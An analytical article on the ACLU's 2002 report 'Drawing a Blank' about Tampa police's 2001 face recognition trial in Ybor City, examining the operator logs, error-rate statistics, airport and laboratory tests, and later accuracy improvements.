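# "Drawing a Blank": the ACLU's 2002 report on face recognition in Tampa

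## The Tampa cameras and the request for police records

*Drawing a Blank*, by Jay Stanley and Barry Steinhardt, is a short report on one of the first American trials of face recognition on public streets. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published it on 3 January 2002. Face recognition software compares an image of a face with stored images and scores how alike they are. In June 2001, police in Tampa, Florida, connected such software to the cameras in Ybor City, the city's nightlife district. Stanley and Steinhardt reported from the police department's records that the system had never correctly identified anyone in its database of photographs, had led to no arrests and had raised many false alarms. They also reported that the police had not used it since 11 August 2001.

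Steinhardt was associate director of the ACLU and had signed two of the letters asking for those records. Stanley was new to the organisation, having joined after January 2001. Vice's *That Time the Super Bowl Secretly Used Facial Recognition Software on Fans*, a retrospective from fifteen years later, identifies him as a senior policy analyst there.

### Two systems in one city

Tampa police tried face recognition twice in 2001, with software from two companies, Viisage and Visionics. The Viisage trial came first and lasted a week. It was held for the Super Bowl, which Tampa hosted on 28 January. A Pennsylvania firm, Graphco Technologies, lent the police a system called FaceTrac that ran on Viisage's software. Cameras at the stadium scanned people as they came in, and nobody had told them about it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Cameras Scanned Crowd at Super Bowl for Criminals*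 (2001), Tampa authorities said that the cameras had picked out 19 people with criminal histories, none of them "significant", and the police made no arrests.

The 19 hits were still being cited years later, but it seems that nobody confirmed who the people were. Detective Bill Todd, who ran the later Ybor City project, called the hits "unconfirmed" in a television interview, CNN's *Detective, ACLU Rep Debate Practice of Linking Street Cameras to Identifying Computers* (2001). An officer had compared each pair of faces on a screen, but Major Rick Duran told the St. Petersburg Times that officers "could never get through the crowd" (Herdy, 2001, *Ybor police cameras go spy-tech*). Viisage's chief executive still called the number "astounding" in Time's *Welcome to the Snooper Bowl*, and the later Vice article described the 19 as people with outstanding warrants.

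The software in *Drawing a Blank* is FaceIt, made by Visionics of New Jersey, not the FaceTrac system used at the Super Bowl. Tampa police switched FaceIt on in Ybor City on Friday 29 June 2001. The two systems are easy to confuse. In its press release *On January 28th, Criminals No Longer Another Face in the Tampa Stadium Crowd* (2001), Graphco Technologies announced that it had also adapted FaceTrac to cameras in Ybor City for the week of the game, five months before FaceIt arrived. David Watkins, whom that release names as Graphco's managing director, was installing FaceIt in June under the name of another firm, Advanced Biometric Imaging. When the CNN presenter remarked that the new system sounded similar to the one at the Super Bowl, Todd answered "Exactly." Two years later the Los Angeles Times' *One Last City Is Scanning for Faces in the Crowd* described Tampa as testing the same system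 first at the stadium and then in the street. But the 19 hits, whatever their value, came from Viisage's software, so they are not evidence about FaceIt, and FaceIt's record in Ybor City should not be held against Viisage.

### How FaceIt worked

The city had paid for the cameras in 1997 as part of a long effort to turn Ybor City into a place where visitors would spend money. *The Tampa "Smart CCTV" Experiment* (Gates, 2010) traces that effort back to the clearances of the 1960s. There were 36 cameras, mostly along Seventh Avenue. Visionics lent the software free for a year, after which the department could buy it for $30,000. Todd told The Christian Science Monitor in *Smile, you're on police camera* (2001) that if there were no arrests, "We'll probably not continue to use it".

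The software compares passing faces with a database of photographs called the watch list. Todd told Herdy that at the launch it held people with active warrants from the county sheriff and sex offenders from a state list, though the department's written rules turned out to allow much more. The size of the list is uncertain. *Tampa Police Award Deal for Facial ID System* (Washington Technology, 2001) gave a figure of about 30,000 images for the system when fully running. In September, *Florida city's high-tech police surveillance draws criticism* (Dobbin, 2001) put it at 1,000.

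Each scan began when an officer, watching ten monitors in a police office in Ybor City, picked a face out of the crowd and zoomed in on it with a joystick. At first, according to Police1, only one of the 36 cameras could use the software at a time. The software also needed a fairly frontal view. On the first day, Herdy watched Watkins follow a young woman on camera from a building several yards away. He coached her to "turn around" when she stopped at a shop window with her back to the camera.

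Once it had a usable image, the software measured the face at about 80 points around the eyes, nose and cheekbones and turned the measurements into a numerical file called a template. It compared this template with those of the photographs on the watch list and scored each resemblance from 1 to 10. A score of 8.5 or above set off an alarm, a "whoop whoop" in Herdy's account. The operator then looked at the two pictures side by side. If they seemed to show the same person, the operator radioed officers in the street, who stopped the person and asked for identification. Someone who proved to be wanted would go to jail, and anyone else would get an explanation and could leave. The police logged the incident. Todd said on CNN that faces that matched nothing were discarded at once; *Camera Shy*, in Government Technology, reports that Visionics put the time at five to ten seconds.

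The human check was very important to the police. "We don't depend on the software to make a positive identification," Todd told Government Technology. According to the same article, the alarm went off when a face matched at least 85 percent of the points of a stored image, which is probably a loose rendering of the 8.5 score. Neither figure is a probability. A score of 8.5 means that two templates are very similar by the software's measure, not that there is an 85 percent chance they belong to the same person.

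The alarm sounds when a match reaches a certain score, called the threshold, which the operator can change. A false alarm (or false positive) is an alert for someone who is not the person in the matched photograph. A miss is a failure to alert when someone on the watch list is in front of the camera. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses, and lowering it does the opposite. Both errors occur because two pictures of one person can look different when the light and angle change, while pictures of two strangers can look very similar. For example, a wanted man half turned away under a street lamp might score 8.7 against his own police photograph, while a student who resembles another fugitive scores 8.9. A threshold of 8.5 would set off the alarm for both, and raising it to 9 would set it off for neither. Because the student scores higher, no threshold can catch the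 wanted man without also flagging the student. Avoiding both errors would require better pictures or better software, which could push the scores of true and false matches further apart.

The length of the watch list also affects the number of false alarms, because the software compares every face with every photograph. If a stranger has one chance in 100,000 (an invented figure) of passing the threshold against any single photograph, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm for that person with N photographs is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^N. This is about 1 percent for a list of 1,000 and about 26 percent for a list of 30,000. A department that wants a long list and few false alarms has to raise the threshold, which makes the software miss more people who are on the list. So Visionics's claim to Government Technology of an error rate below 1 percent under optimal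 conditions is not much use unless we know which of the two errors it counts, at what threshold and against how many photographs.

### The dispute of July 2001

Opposition formed within days. On 5 July Howard Simon, director of the ACLU of Florida, told CNN that the police could not drag people off the street into a line-up without suspecting them of something, and so should not be able to do it by computer. Todd replied that an officer on a corner with a handful of photographs does the same thing, a comparison the police and their allies on the council would use all summer. He also said courts had held that nobody on a public street can expect privacy. He had support on the law as it stood. Two months earlier, in *Super Bowl Surveillance*, Woodward (2001), of the research institute RAND, had judged the stadium trial almost certainly constitutional, because the Supreme Court does not treat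 features constantly on public view, such as a face, as private. But Woodward wanted written rules on who could go on a watch list, and he wanted the system used openly.

On 11 July the ACLU gained an unlikely partner in Dick Armey, the conservative Texas Republican who was House majority leader. Their joint statement, the ACLU's *Proliferation of Surveillance Devices Threatens Privacy* (2001), called on all state and local governments to stop using the technology. Armey promised to ask for congressional hearings and a study of how much federal money was going into it. Most of the statement is about privacy, but it also makes a shaky claim about accuracy. It cites a government test in which computers wrongly rejected 43 percent of pairs of posed photographs of the same person taken 18 months apart, and concludes that police would too often stop the innocent. Wrong rejections of that kind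 let wanted people get past the camera, but by themselves have no bearing on how many innocent people set off the alarm.

The next Saturday about 100 people demonstrated in Ybor City, some in masks and one with a bar code stuck to her forehead, as the Associated Press reported in *Surveillance Cameras Incite Protest* (2001). Several members of the Tampa City Council said that they "had no idea" they had voted for the system, and the council held a hearing on it on 19 July. *Facecam update* (McCullagh, 2001), a collection of local coverage that the journalist Declan McCullagh compiled for his mailing list, includes a column by Howard Troxler of the St. Petersburg Times, who counted 15 speakers against the cameras and four in favour. One of the four worked for the company trying to sell the software and another for a different security firm. The council then split 3–3 on whether to ask Mayor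 Dick Greco to end the experiment. Local reports disagree about whether Greco, who favoured the system, or the absent seventh member, Charlie Miranda, was to break the tie. The experiment went on, and by early September, Dobbin reported, the council had approved the free year, with Rose Ferlita as its only outspoken critic.

On 6 August 2001, three police officers went to a building site to ask a worker named Rob Milliron whether he was wanted in Oklahoma for child neglect. He was not. A camera had captured his face in Ybor City in June, and the police had used the picture to demonstrate FaceIt to reporters. A national magazine published the picture, and a woman in Tulsa mistook him for her former husband and called the Tampa police. The St. Petersburg Times' *They 'made me feel like a criminal'* (2001) reports that the software had never flagged him. The mistake was the woman's, though it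 depended on a picture from the police cameras.

### The request for records

The ACLU of Florida had been asking the city for documents since the week of the Super Bowl. Its first request, which the ACLU (2001) made public on 1 February, concerned the stadium trial, and at the end of June its lawyers were still threatening to sue over the unanswered parts. The request behind *Drawing a Blank* was a new one, under the Florida law that opens government records to the public. Steinhardt and Simon sent it to an assistant city attorney on 2 August 2001. The letter, which survives with its successors in the ACLU's *Use of Facial Recognition at Super Bowl and in Tampa* (2001), asks for any documents about:

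- how the city had decided to use the system, including its dealings with the companies and any evaluations of accuracy
- where the cameras were
- what the system could do, including its accuracy rates in operation
- the training and instructions that staff received
- the contents of the image databases, and how people came to be in them
- what happened during and after an identification, including logs of the software's results, operators' comments and any arrests
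- future plans

The ACLU asked the city to say within two weeks whether it would hand over the documents. The city did not reply, and before the ACLU wrote again, the attacks of 11 September had changed the demand for the technology. The hearings that Armey had wanted, which Congress was expecting in early September, took place in October. By then, as Gates describes, the subject had shifted from limits on the police to how quickly airports and border posts could get the cameras. Airports in Boston, Providence, San Francisco, Fresno and Palm Beach were soon setting up systems. The ACLU also turned its attention to airports. Its *Face-Recognition Technology* lists statements on Tampa in July, the Rhode Island airport in October and Fresno in November.

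Ybor City's system was idle all this time. Dobbin's article, published two days before the attacks, still describes a running experiment, although the last log sheet dates from four weeks earlier. Todd admitted to her that there had been no matches or arrests so far. The lack of matches and arrests was therefore public well before the ACLU had any documents, but the records could add information about the false alarms and the shutdown.

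Steinhardt and Simon wrote again on 19 October to ask whether the city would comply without legal action. On 27 November Randall Marshall, the Florida affiliate's legal director, gave the city until the end of the week to comply and said he would otherwise prepare a lawsuit. The documents came on 4 December. Stanley and Steinhardt list the logs that operators filled in between 12 July and 11 August, a memorandum of understanding between Visionics and the police, the department's standard operating procedure for the software, and a training video. They mention no evaluation of accuracy, though the August letter had asked for one. They therefore had to judge FaceIt's performance from the log sheets, most of which were blank, and from what Todd would tell them by telephone.

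## What the operator logs prove and what they leave open

The logs are sheets on which officers noted each alert and what they concluded about it. Stanley and Steinhardt say they received all the logs that existed. The logs cover 12 July to 11 August 2001 but have entries only for 12, 13, 14 and 20 July. Officers recorded 14 alerts, all of them false alarms. In two cases the software had matched a passer-by with a photograph of someone of the opposite sex. Officers ruled out three more because of age, weight or another obvious difference. Next to the other nine they wrote only "not subject".

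The software had no rule against matching a man with a woman. The Los Angeles Times noted that the same product, used by police in Virginia Beach, did not distinguish between the sexes. The nine unexplained entries are weaker evidence than the five obvious errors, because "not subject" might mean that a patrol had checked someone's identification, or only that the officer at the monitor thought the two pictures looked different. An officer judging by eye could have dismissed a true match. There is no sign that this happened, but we have only the officers' judgement for those nine.

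An officer could deal with fourteen false alarms in four nights, but the system made no true matches. In a 19 July article cited in "Drawing a Blank", Lane DeGregory of the St. Petersburg Times described watching an operator capture 457 faces in one night. If that night was typical, about one face in 130 set off a false alarm. DeGregory also reported an average of five alarms a night, still a manageable number, which would make the rate about one in 90.

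### The blank sheets and the missing weeks

The sheets are blank after 20 July. Based on their conversations with the police, Stanley and Steinhardt offer two explanations, which could both be true. The department may have raised the threshold because of the false alarms, which would probably have made them rare. Or the officers may have decided, on their own or under orders, to write down only genuine matches, and there were none. If only the record-keeping changed, the false alarms may have continued as before, and 14 is a minimum count of them.

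The operators may also have lost interest. They had to zoom in on each face by hand, and Stanley and Steinhardt would not have been surprised if, after so many negative results, they went back to watching the screens for trouble. A blank sheet could mean that the threshold was stricter, that a false alarm went unrecorded, or that the officer had scanned hardly anybody.

There are no sheets for the first 13 days, although Herdy had reported at the launch that officers would log each incident. For that period we depend on what the police said. In mid-July Time reported that the cameras had not yet led to any arrests. On 17 and 18 December Detective Todd confirmed to Stanley and Steinhardt by telephone that the system had never correctly identified anyone on the street. Their claim that it "never" did so therefore depends on what Todd said as well as on the logs. His statement is good evidence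 because he ran the project and would have wanted to report a success.

Todd also confirmed that the system had been out of service since 11 August, the date of the last log sheet. That sheet is marked "N/A", which he said might mean that officers had used the software only for a test or demonstration that day, so regular use may have ended earlier.

### Why the logs give no miss rate

Calculating a miss rate requires knowing how many people on the watch list passed the camera. The Tampa logs record only alerts, so they can't show whether the software missed anyone. They would look the same whether nobody on the list was scanned that summer or 50 people on it were scanned and all 50 were missed.

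For the system to identify a wanted person, that person had to come to Ybor City, an officer had to zoom in on their face, and the software had to match it with the right photograph. Only the last step depended on the software's accuracy, and few visitors' faces reached it. DeGregory's article put the crowd on a typical Friday at 125,000, so the 457 captured faces were 0.37 percent of it.

Suppose that 10 people on the watch list came every night for 20 nights, making 200 visits, and that the software was perfect. The number of nights is realistic. According to Krause, in *Fla. Police Eliminate Controversial Facial-Recognition System*, a Tampa Tribune article from August 2003, an officer watched the cameras on Thursdays, Fridays and Saturdays. If the schedule was the same in 2001, there were 20 such nights between 29 June and 11 August. The chance that the operator captured none of the wanted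 people is then

(1 − 457/125,000)^200 ≈ 0.48.

Even perfect software would have had about a 48 percent chance of finding nobody. This estimate assumes that the operator picked faces at random, captured 457 different people every night, and had the same small chance of catching each wanted visitor. Real operators do not pick at random. They may prefer people who look suspicious, which could help them find fugitives, or people standing in good light, which fugitives might avoid.

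The result also depends on the size of the crowd, for which the police gave inconsistent figures. Todd told CNN that it could reach 150,000 on weekend nights, but Gates quotes him elsewhere as saying 30,000. Major Duran gave Herdy a figure of 70,000. The Christian Science Monitor reported up to 100,000.

| Visitors per night | Share captured | Chance that perfect software finds nobody in 200 visits |
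|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 0.30% | 54% |
| 125,000 | 0.37% | 48% |
| 100,000 | 0.46% | 40% |
| 70,000 | 0.65% | 27% |
| 30,000 | 1.52% | 5% |

Some of the disagreement may come from counting different things. Duran's number could be for a whole weekend, and Todd's 30,000 could be the crowd in the street at one moment. The calculation requires the number of different people who came in one night.

The strength of the logs as evidence depends heavily on which visitor figure is used. Useless software would certainly find nobody. With 125,000 visitors, perfect software would also find nobody about half the time. The lack of matches is then only about twice as likely if the software is useless as if it is perfect, which is weak evidence against FaceIt. With 30,000 visitors, it is more than 20 times as likely, which is strong evidence. Stanley and Steinhardt cite the 125,000 figure to show how small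 the chance of a genuine match was, but a smaller chance also makes the absence of matches weaker evidence against the software.

### The objections from Visionics and Techdirt

Frances Zelazny, a spokesperson for Visionics, made a similar point in Security Sales & Integration's *ACLU SAYS FACIAL RECOGNITION TECHNOLOGY INVASIVE, INEFFECTIVE* (2002): "Maybe there was no criminal present in Ybor City" while the system was on. It is hard to believe that several weeks of crowds that size included no criminals at all. Gates describes the district's crime rate as high for Tampa, though Todd had told Nextgov's *Police cameras scan for criminals* (2001) that there was not a lot of crime there. But the software could only find criminals on its list, which was short. Joseph Atick, the chief executive of Visionics, partly blamed the list's size for the lack of identifications, according to Washington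 Technology's *Facing trouble* (2002), which put the database at about 900 fugitives and missing persons.

Ten wanted visitors a night is a high estimate for a list of 900, since it means that one in every 90 people on the list was in Ybor City on any given night. If only one came each night, even perfect software would have had a 93 percent chance of finding nobody in 20 nights with a crowd of 125,000, and a 74 percent chance with a crowd of 30,000. Zelazny's objection therefore holds as a defence of FaceIt's accuracy, but it is a poor defence of the Tampa project, because if wanted people hardly ever passed the cameras, more accurate software would not have helped the police much.

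The plan was to enlarge the database to more than 45,000 images. That would let the software identify more wanted people, but it would also produce more false alarms. One alert for every 130 faces, each compared with 900 photographs, is about one false match in 118,000 comparisons. If the comparisons are independent and the threshold stays the same, the chance that an innocent passer-by sets off the alarm with 45,000 photographs is 1 − (1 − 1/118,000)^45,000, or about 32 percent. On a night with 457 captured faces, that is around 145 false alarms. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 14 alerts, but a database that large would clearly have been unworkable at the old threshold.

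In *Does Face Recognition Work?*, the technology blog Techdirt said it was unclear how the ACLU could know that the system did not work when a 12-month trial had stopped after two months, and thought the ACLU was "claiming victory a little too early". Replying in the comments, someone signing as Mike asked who had set the rule that a system must catch a criminal within two months, and suggested that it might have caught one in the first week of the third.

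Todd had told The Christian Science Monitor that the police would probably give up the system without arrests, but he had also agreed on CNN that they would assess it after a year. Two months was too short by the one-year standard. Fourteen alerts is also a small sample. If one alert in ten were genuine in the long run, all 14 would still be false about 23 percent of the time.

Neither objection undermines Stanley and Steinhardt's report that the deployment produced false alarms, no identifications and no arrests, and was shut down in August. But their broader conclusion, that the software "performs at least as badly in real-world conditions" as in controlled experiments, is unsupported. Testers in those experiments could count misses because they knew who was in front of the camera, and there is no such count for Ybor City.

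### Why the police stopped

Todd told Stanley and Steinhardt that the police had redrawn their districts and had to train new officers on the system, and that the department meant to start using it again. Stanley and Steinhardt did not believe that this fully explained why the police had stopped using it. They argued that the police would not have left the software unused for so long "because of a mere redistricting process" if they had found it valuable.

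This is a reasonable suspicion. Herdy had reported that only a dozen officers were trained at the launch and that one or two at a time were enough to run the system. Training a few replacements should not have taken four months, especially since the department already had a training video.

The explanation also changed. In January 2002 the police told Washington Technology that they had turned the system off because of a glitch in the operating system on which FaceIt ran. Todd said that Visionics's product had not caused the problem, and that the interruption did not mean the department had lost interest in the technology. The redistricting and the glitch could both have happened. But as far as Stanley and Steinhardt's account shows, Todd had not mentioned a glitch to them a month earlier, and in August 2003 Krause wrote that the police had released no explanation.

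The people who decided on the shutdown know better than the ACLU why they did so, as Mike argued on Techdirt, but they also had a reason to prefer an explanation that did not embarrass them. None of the records that Stanley and Steinhardt describe gives a reason for the shutdown. Gates later wrote that the documents showed the police had stopped using the software "precisely because of its poor performance", which presents the ACLU's inference as a finding. It is safer to say that the software had given the police little reason to resume using it soon.

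### The second attempt, 2002–2003

The police switched the system on again on 17 January 2002, two weeks after *Drawing a Blank* came out. It had been idle for just over five months. The ACLU's press release for the report, *Poor Performance of Tampa's Face-Recognition Technology* (2002), had prematurely called the system "seemingly abandoned".

Visionics had installed a newer version, FaceIt Argus, at no extra cost to the city. It could take faces from six cameras at a time instead of one, and according to Krause, the company had also adapted it to the low light of the streets. Todd told Washington Technology that Ybor City was the hardest environment for face recognition, and that the department had learned about camera positions, response times and managing the database. Steinhardt answered that no upgrade would overcome distance and bad lighting. The restart is only weak evidence that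 the police had not given up on the software in August, because the upgrade was free and the ACLU had just put the shutdown in the news.

In May 2002 Security Sales & Integration's *Ybor City Surveillance Cameras Yielding No Arrests* (2002) reported many false positives and still no correct identification. The police nevertheless intended to recommend the system to the city council at its coming review. Kopel and Krause (2002), in *Face the Facts*, an article in the magazine Reason, wrote that the police denied having abandoned face recognition and said they were revamping it to work with more cameras. (This is Michael Krause, not the Tribune's reporter.)

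This second period could be much stronger evidence than the logs. The watch list had grown to more than 24,000 photographs according to the Tribune's Krause, or 30,000 according to Nextgov's *Tampa drops face software* (2003), so Atick could no longer blame a short list. If six cameras captured six times as many faces, the crowd was 125,000, and just one wanted person came each night, perfect software would have had only about a 3 percent chance of finding nobody over a year of three nights a week. But Gates found it unclear whether the police ever went back to using the system in earnest. If they seldom turned it on, another year without a match is very weak evidence about the software.

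The police shut the software down for good on 19 August 2003. The department chose not to renew its annual agreement with the company, which had become Identix after a merger. In Security Sales & Integration's *Tampa Police Nix Facial Recognition*, Police Chief Bennie Holder explained that the software had "proved reliable in testing" but had produced no positive identifications or arrests.

Captain Bob Guidara, a police spokesman, told the Los Angeles Times that "it didn't work" and that the system had never alerted the police to any criminal. Another spokesman, Joe Durkin, whom Gates quotes, "wouldn't consider it a failure". He pointed out that the trial had cost the city nothing, according to a St. Petersburg Times report quoted in the blog post *Still, more successful than the Devil Rays* (Jumping to Conclusions, 2003), and he suggested the cameras might have kept wanted people away.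 Identix said the technology needed safeguards and society had to be comfortable with it, but Durkin told the Tribune that Holder had ended the project over the lack of arrests, not over privacy.

The three men agreed that the software had not led to a single arrest. By then, early sceptics of the ACLU's claim agreed too. Techdirt's *Tampa Ditches Face Recognition After It Catches Exactly No One In Two* (2003) saw "a bit more evidence" that such systems were useless in a general crowd. The 36 cameras stayed up. Durkin said that officers watching them had made arrests for drug dealing and fights, so the cameras were useful to the police even without face recognition.

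Holder's praise for the software and Guidara's verdict can both be right if Holder meant how well it recognised faces and Guidara meant how useful it was to the police. Guidara told the Tribune that, in a test, FaceIt had identified about 80 percent of the people whom the police had put on the list and sent into Ybor City. Asked why it had found nobody in normal use, he said, "That's a good question," and referred the reporter to the manufacturer.

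## Tests with volunteers, laboratory evaluations and other street systems

The test behind Guidara's 80 percent figure could measure misses, unlike the operator logs. But the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people took part, how old their photographs were and whether they looked at the cameras. Researchers and airports ran better-documented tests in the same years.

Stanley and Steinhardt also cited evidence from outside Tampa. They wrote that two government studies had found that face recognition "performed poorly even under ideal conditions", with people looking straight into the camera under bright lights. They also cited a trial of FaceIt by the security consultant Richard Smith, and noted that the Immigration and Naturalization Service had given up on face recognition after trying it on people in cars at the Mexican border.

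### The two government studies

*The FERET Evaluation Methodology for Face-Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Moon and colleagues, 1998) describes the last round of FERET, a Defense Department programme for testing face recognition software. In this round, held in September 1996 and March 1997, each program received a photograph and ranked up to 1,196 people by how much they resembled it. Everyone in the photographs was also in the database, so a program could pick the wrong person but could not raise a false alarm over a stranger. Visionics did not take part in this round.

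Visionics did take part in the other study, the Facial Recognition Vendor Test 2000. Blackburn, Bone and Phillips (*Evaluation Report*, 2001) gave five companies 13,872 images and 72 hours to compare each one with all the others. Only three companies, including Visionics, finished. The table shows how often the best program ranked the right person first. The FERET scores are for programs that located the face without help.

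| Photographs compared | Test | People in database | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session, different expression | FERET | 1,196 | 95% |
| Mostly different days | FERET | 1,196 | 57–58% |
| At least 18 months apart | Vendor Test 2000 | 1,196 | 65% |
| About a year apart, database photos in mugshot lighting | Vendor Test 2000 | 227 | 55% |
| About a year apart, database photos in overhead lighting | Vendor Test 2000 | 226 | 35% |

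The best program was right 95 percent of the time under ideal conditions, with two frontal pictures from one sitting, so "poorly even under ideal conditions" is not a fair summary. Scores were poor when months or years separated the pictures, even if the person faced the camera in good light. This is still a problem for the police, whose watch lists consist of old photographs. The best score for pictures taken 18 months apart was 65 percent, which is probably why Kopel and Krause said that the systems in the Defense Department's test failed a third of the time.

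The 2000 test also covered conditions closer to those in Ybor City. Scores held steady while a face was turned less than 25 degrees from the camera and fell sharply beyond 40 degrees. They also dropped as people moved from two metres away to five, and were much worse when the software had to match an outdoor picture with an indoor one.

Blackburn and colleagues also tested each product on live people, and these tests give the best early evidence about FaceIt itself. They loaded it with 165 photographs from an old badge system, including one of each of three volunteers. The volunteers then walked towards a camera from at most 12 feet away, and the software had ten seconds to identify them. FaceIt picked the right person in 15 of 52 tries (one more entry is unclear) and otherwise found nobody. None of the other four products ever picked the right person. When Visionics could photograph the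 volunteers with its own equipment in the same room, FaceIt succeeded in 30 of 52 tries, though three of its rivals then did better.

The test had only three volunteers, and no strangers walked up to the camera, so it can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate. But FaceIt had the same task in Tampa, matching a live face with an old photograph taken by someone else, and in this test, a year before the Tampa launch, it failed about 70 percent of the time in a quiet room.

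Smith's trial supports the same conclusion, but neither account of it gives counts, so they don't show how often FaceIt failed. According to Stanley and Steinhardt, he found that FaceIt had trouble with changes in lighting, camera quality, angle, expression and background, and with sunglasses and even ordinary glasses. Kopel and Krause add that he concluded an airport would need special walkways with controlled light, where passengers walked in single file without hats or glasses and looked straight at a camera at head height.

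### Palm Beach and Logan airports

In March 2002 Palm Beach International Airport tried FaceIt Argus, the version that Tampa had received in January, at the security checkpoint of one concourse. Fifteen employees had their photographs in a database of 250. Over four weeks they went through the checkpoint 958 times, and the system recognised them 455 times, or 47 percent. It also raised 1,081 false alarms over passengers and other employees, two or three an hour.

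These were interim results from an eight-week trial. The ACLU obtained them under the same Florida law it had used in Tampa, and its *Flaws in Face-Recognition at Palm Beach Airport* (2002) quotes the airport's summary of the problems. Glare and tinted lenses made glasses "problematic". Matching fell substantially when a face was 15 to 30 degrees off the camera's line, a smaller angle than the one at which scores had fallen sharply in the laboratory. Head movement also had a significant effect. The system needed about 250 lux of directional light, which is the level of office lighting and far brighter than an ordinary street at night.

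The employees had recent, good photographs and were not trying to hide, so the system would probably have done worse with real fugitives. But the 47 percent figure is less precise than the 958 attempts suggest, because only 15 people made them, about 64 each. If four of the 15 wore glasses every day, they could account for a large share of the misses. In the earlier FERET tests, Phillips and colleagues split their database into groups of about 200 people, and the average score on repeat photographs ranged from 24 to 69 percent depending on the group.

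Steinhardt was wrong to call the system "less accurate than a coin toss", because he ignored the passengers who set off no alarm. About 5,000 people a day passed through the checkpoint. A coin toss would have stopped about 2,500 of them, while the software raised fewer than 40 false alarms a day. An employee on the list was about 60 times as likely to set off the alarm as a passer-by who was not on it.

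Bowyer (2004), in *Face Recognition Technology*, defended the result on other grounds. He argued that a terrorist might stay away from an airport with a 50 percent chance of catching him, and that more checkpoints would raise the chance. If each checkpoint caught him 50 percent of the time, the terrorist would get past two one time in four and past three one time in eight. Bowyer limited this calculation to misses that are more or less random, such as those from a stray reflection. If a man's glasses defeat the first camera, they may well defeat the other two. Each new checkpoint also adds false alarms.

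Boston's Logan airport ran a similar trial of two systems in 2002. According to press reports, the systems detected volunteers 153 times and missed them 96 times, a detection rate of 61 percent. The security contractor who wrote the airport's report considered the number of false positives "excessive". In passages the ACLU published in September 2003, the contractor wrote that watching for them was so tiring that each workstation needed at least two people. One system had started with blurred photographs, which distorted the results so badly that the testers replaced them. The police often can't replace a blurred photograph, since it may be the only one they have of a suspect.

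### Why nearly every alert was false

Even a system that recognised everyone on its list would have produced mostly false alarms at Palm Beach, because hardly anyone who passes an airport checkpoint is a wanted criminal. Suppose that one passenger in 100,000 is on the watch list. This figure is purely illustrative. With 5,000 people a day, about 140,000 pass in four weeks, so we should expect

140,000 × 1/100,000 = 1.4 wanted people, and 1.4 × 0.47 ≈ 0.7 correct alerts.

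The software also raised 1,081 false alarms in the same four weeks. An officer responding to an alert would have about one chance in 1,600 of meeting someone who was on the list. Even if the software missed no one on the list, the chance would be only about one in 770. The alerts would be worth answering only if there were far fewer false alarms, but in 2002 raising the threshold enough to reduce them that much would have increased a miss rate that was already above half.

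The airport's alarm rate was not unusually high. Bowyer puts it at about 0.4 percent of the 10,000 face images the system captured each day, or one in 260. Judging by the logs, Tampa's rate was about one in 130, with a list more than three times as long.

### Watch-list size and outdoor light

The next government evaluation came too late for *Drawing a Blank*, but it helps to estimate what FaceIt could have done in Ybor City. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002*, Phillips, Grother and colleagues (2003) tested systems from ten companies in July and August 2002, mainly on 121,589 visa photographs of 37,437 people. To measure watch-list performance directly, they set each system so that 1 percent of people not on the list would trigger an alarm. The best system then detected and correctly identified 77 percent of those on a list of 25 people, 69 percent on a list of 300 and 56 percent on a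 list of 3,000. Visionics, by then part of Identix, was among the top three companies.

A false alarm rate of 1 percent fits Tampa well, because it would produce between four and five false alarms on a night with 457 captured faces, close to the five a night that DeGregory reported. Interpolating between lists of 300 and 3,000 gives a detection rate of about 63 percent for a list of 900.

That result is for good indoor photographs. Outdoors, the best score for confirming that two pictures showed the same person fell from 95 to 54 percent, even when both were taken on the same day. If watch-list performance fell in the same proportion outdoors, the best software of 2002 would have recognised about 36 percent of the wanted people whose faces it captured in Ybor City. This is a rough guess, because the outdoor pictures were stills taken in sunlight and a nightlife district has a young crowd.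 The top systems identified 62 percent of 18- to 22-year-olds, against 74 percent of people around 40. Identix's software identified only 26 percent of faces turned to the left or right, but 84 percent when another program first redrew them as if seen from the front.

In the earlier calculation for Tampa, with nightly crowds of 125,000, perfect software had a 48 percent chance of finding nobody, and software that recognised 36 percent of the wanted faces it captured had a 77 percent chance. FaceIt was therefore likely to find nobody even if it was about as good as any software on the market.

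The tests support a good part of what Stanley and Steinhardt concluded. In 2002 face recognition missed 39 percent of volunteers at Logan and 53 percent at Palm Beach, and it would probably have missed more on a street. But this evidence comes from Palm Beach, Logan and the laboratories, and the Tampa logs add very little.

### Virginia Beach and Newham

Two other places had used FaceIt on their streets, and the public evidence about them was similar to Tampa's. The ACLU reported in September 2003 that police in Virginia Beach had not yet matched anyone with the mugshots in their system, which could store up to 30,000. The police still maintained that the system worked. Kent Willis, director of the ACLU of Virginia, asked what it would take to convince them that they were wasting money.

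Newham, a London borough of about 250,000 people, had about 300 cameras linked to FaceIt. Kopel and Krause cite the journalist Jeffrey Rosen, who wrote in The New York Times Magazine in October 2001 that the system had led to no arrests in three years. The people who ran the system did not know who was in its database.

Like the Tampa logs, these reports give no miss rate. Still, bad luck is a less likely explanation when three places using the same product report no arrests over several years. The software may be inaccurate, but too few scanned faces or poorly chosen watch lists could also explain the result, as in Tampa. Any of these problems would make the system useless for catching criminals.

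Newham's officials claimed a different benefit, a fall in crime of nearly 40 percent since 1998. Bowyer would call this working in an "application-behavioral" sense, meaning that people change their behaviour because the system is there, regardless of how well it recognises faces. He also raised the objections that crime figures vary by chance and that criminals may have moved to neighbouring areas. According to Kopel and Krause, street robbery and car theft in Newham were rising again by 2001. Any deterrent effect did not require the software to be accurate. Signs in the borough told criminals that the police knew who they were and where they lived, which the head of monitoring admitted to Rosen was not true.

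### Accuracy today

The finding that face recognition does not work is out of date. In laboratory tests in 2018, the National Institute of Standards and Technology searched 26.6 million photographs, and the best program failed to find the right person in about 0.2 percent of searches. In 2002, the best program failed in 27 percent of searches of a database of 37,437 people.

The change is just as clear in street systems. London's Metropolitan Police compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list, as Tampa did, but the software now scans everyone without an officer having to zoom in. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* adds that the cameras scanned more than three million faces in that period, with a false alert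 rate of 0.0003 percent. That is about ten false alerts in a year, compared with nearly 40 a day at Palm Beach.

Later figures are similar. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, reported more than 2,100 arrests in total, and 12 false alerts from over three million faces in the previous year.

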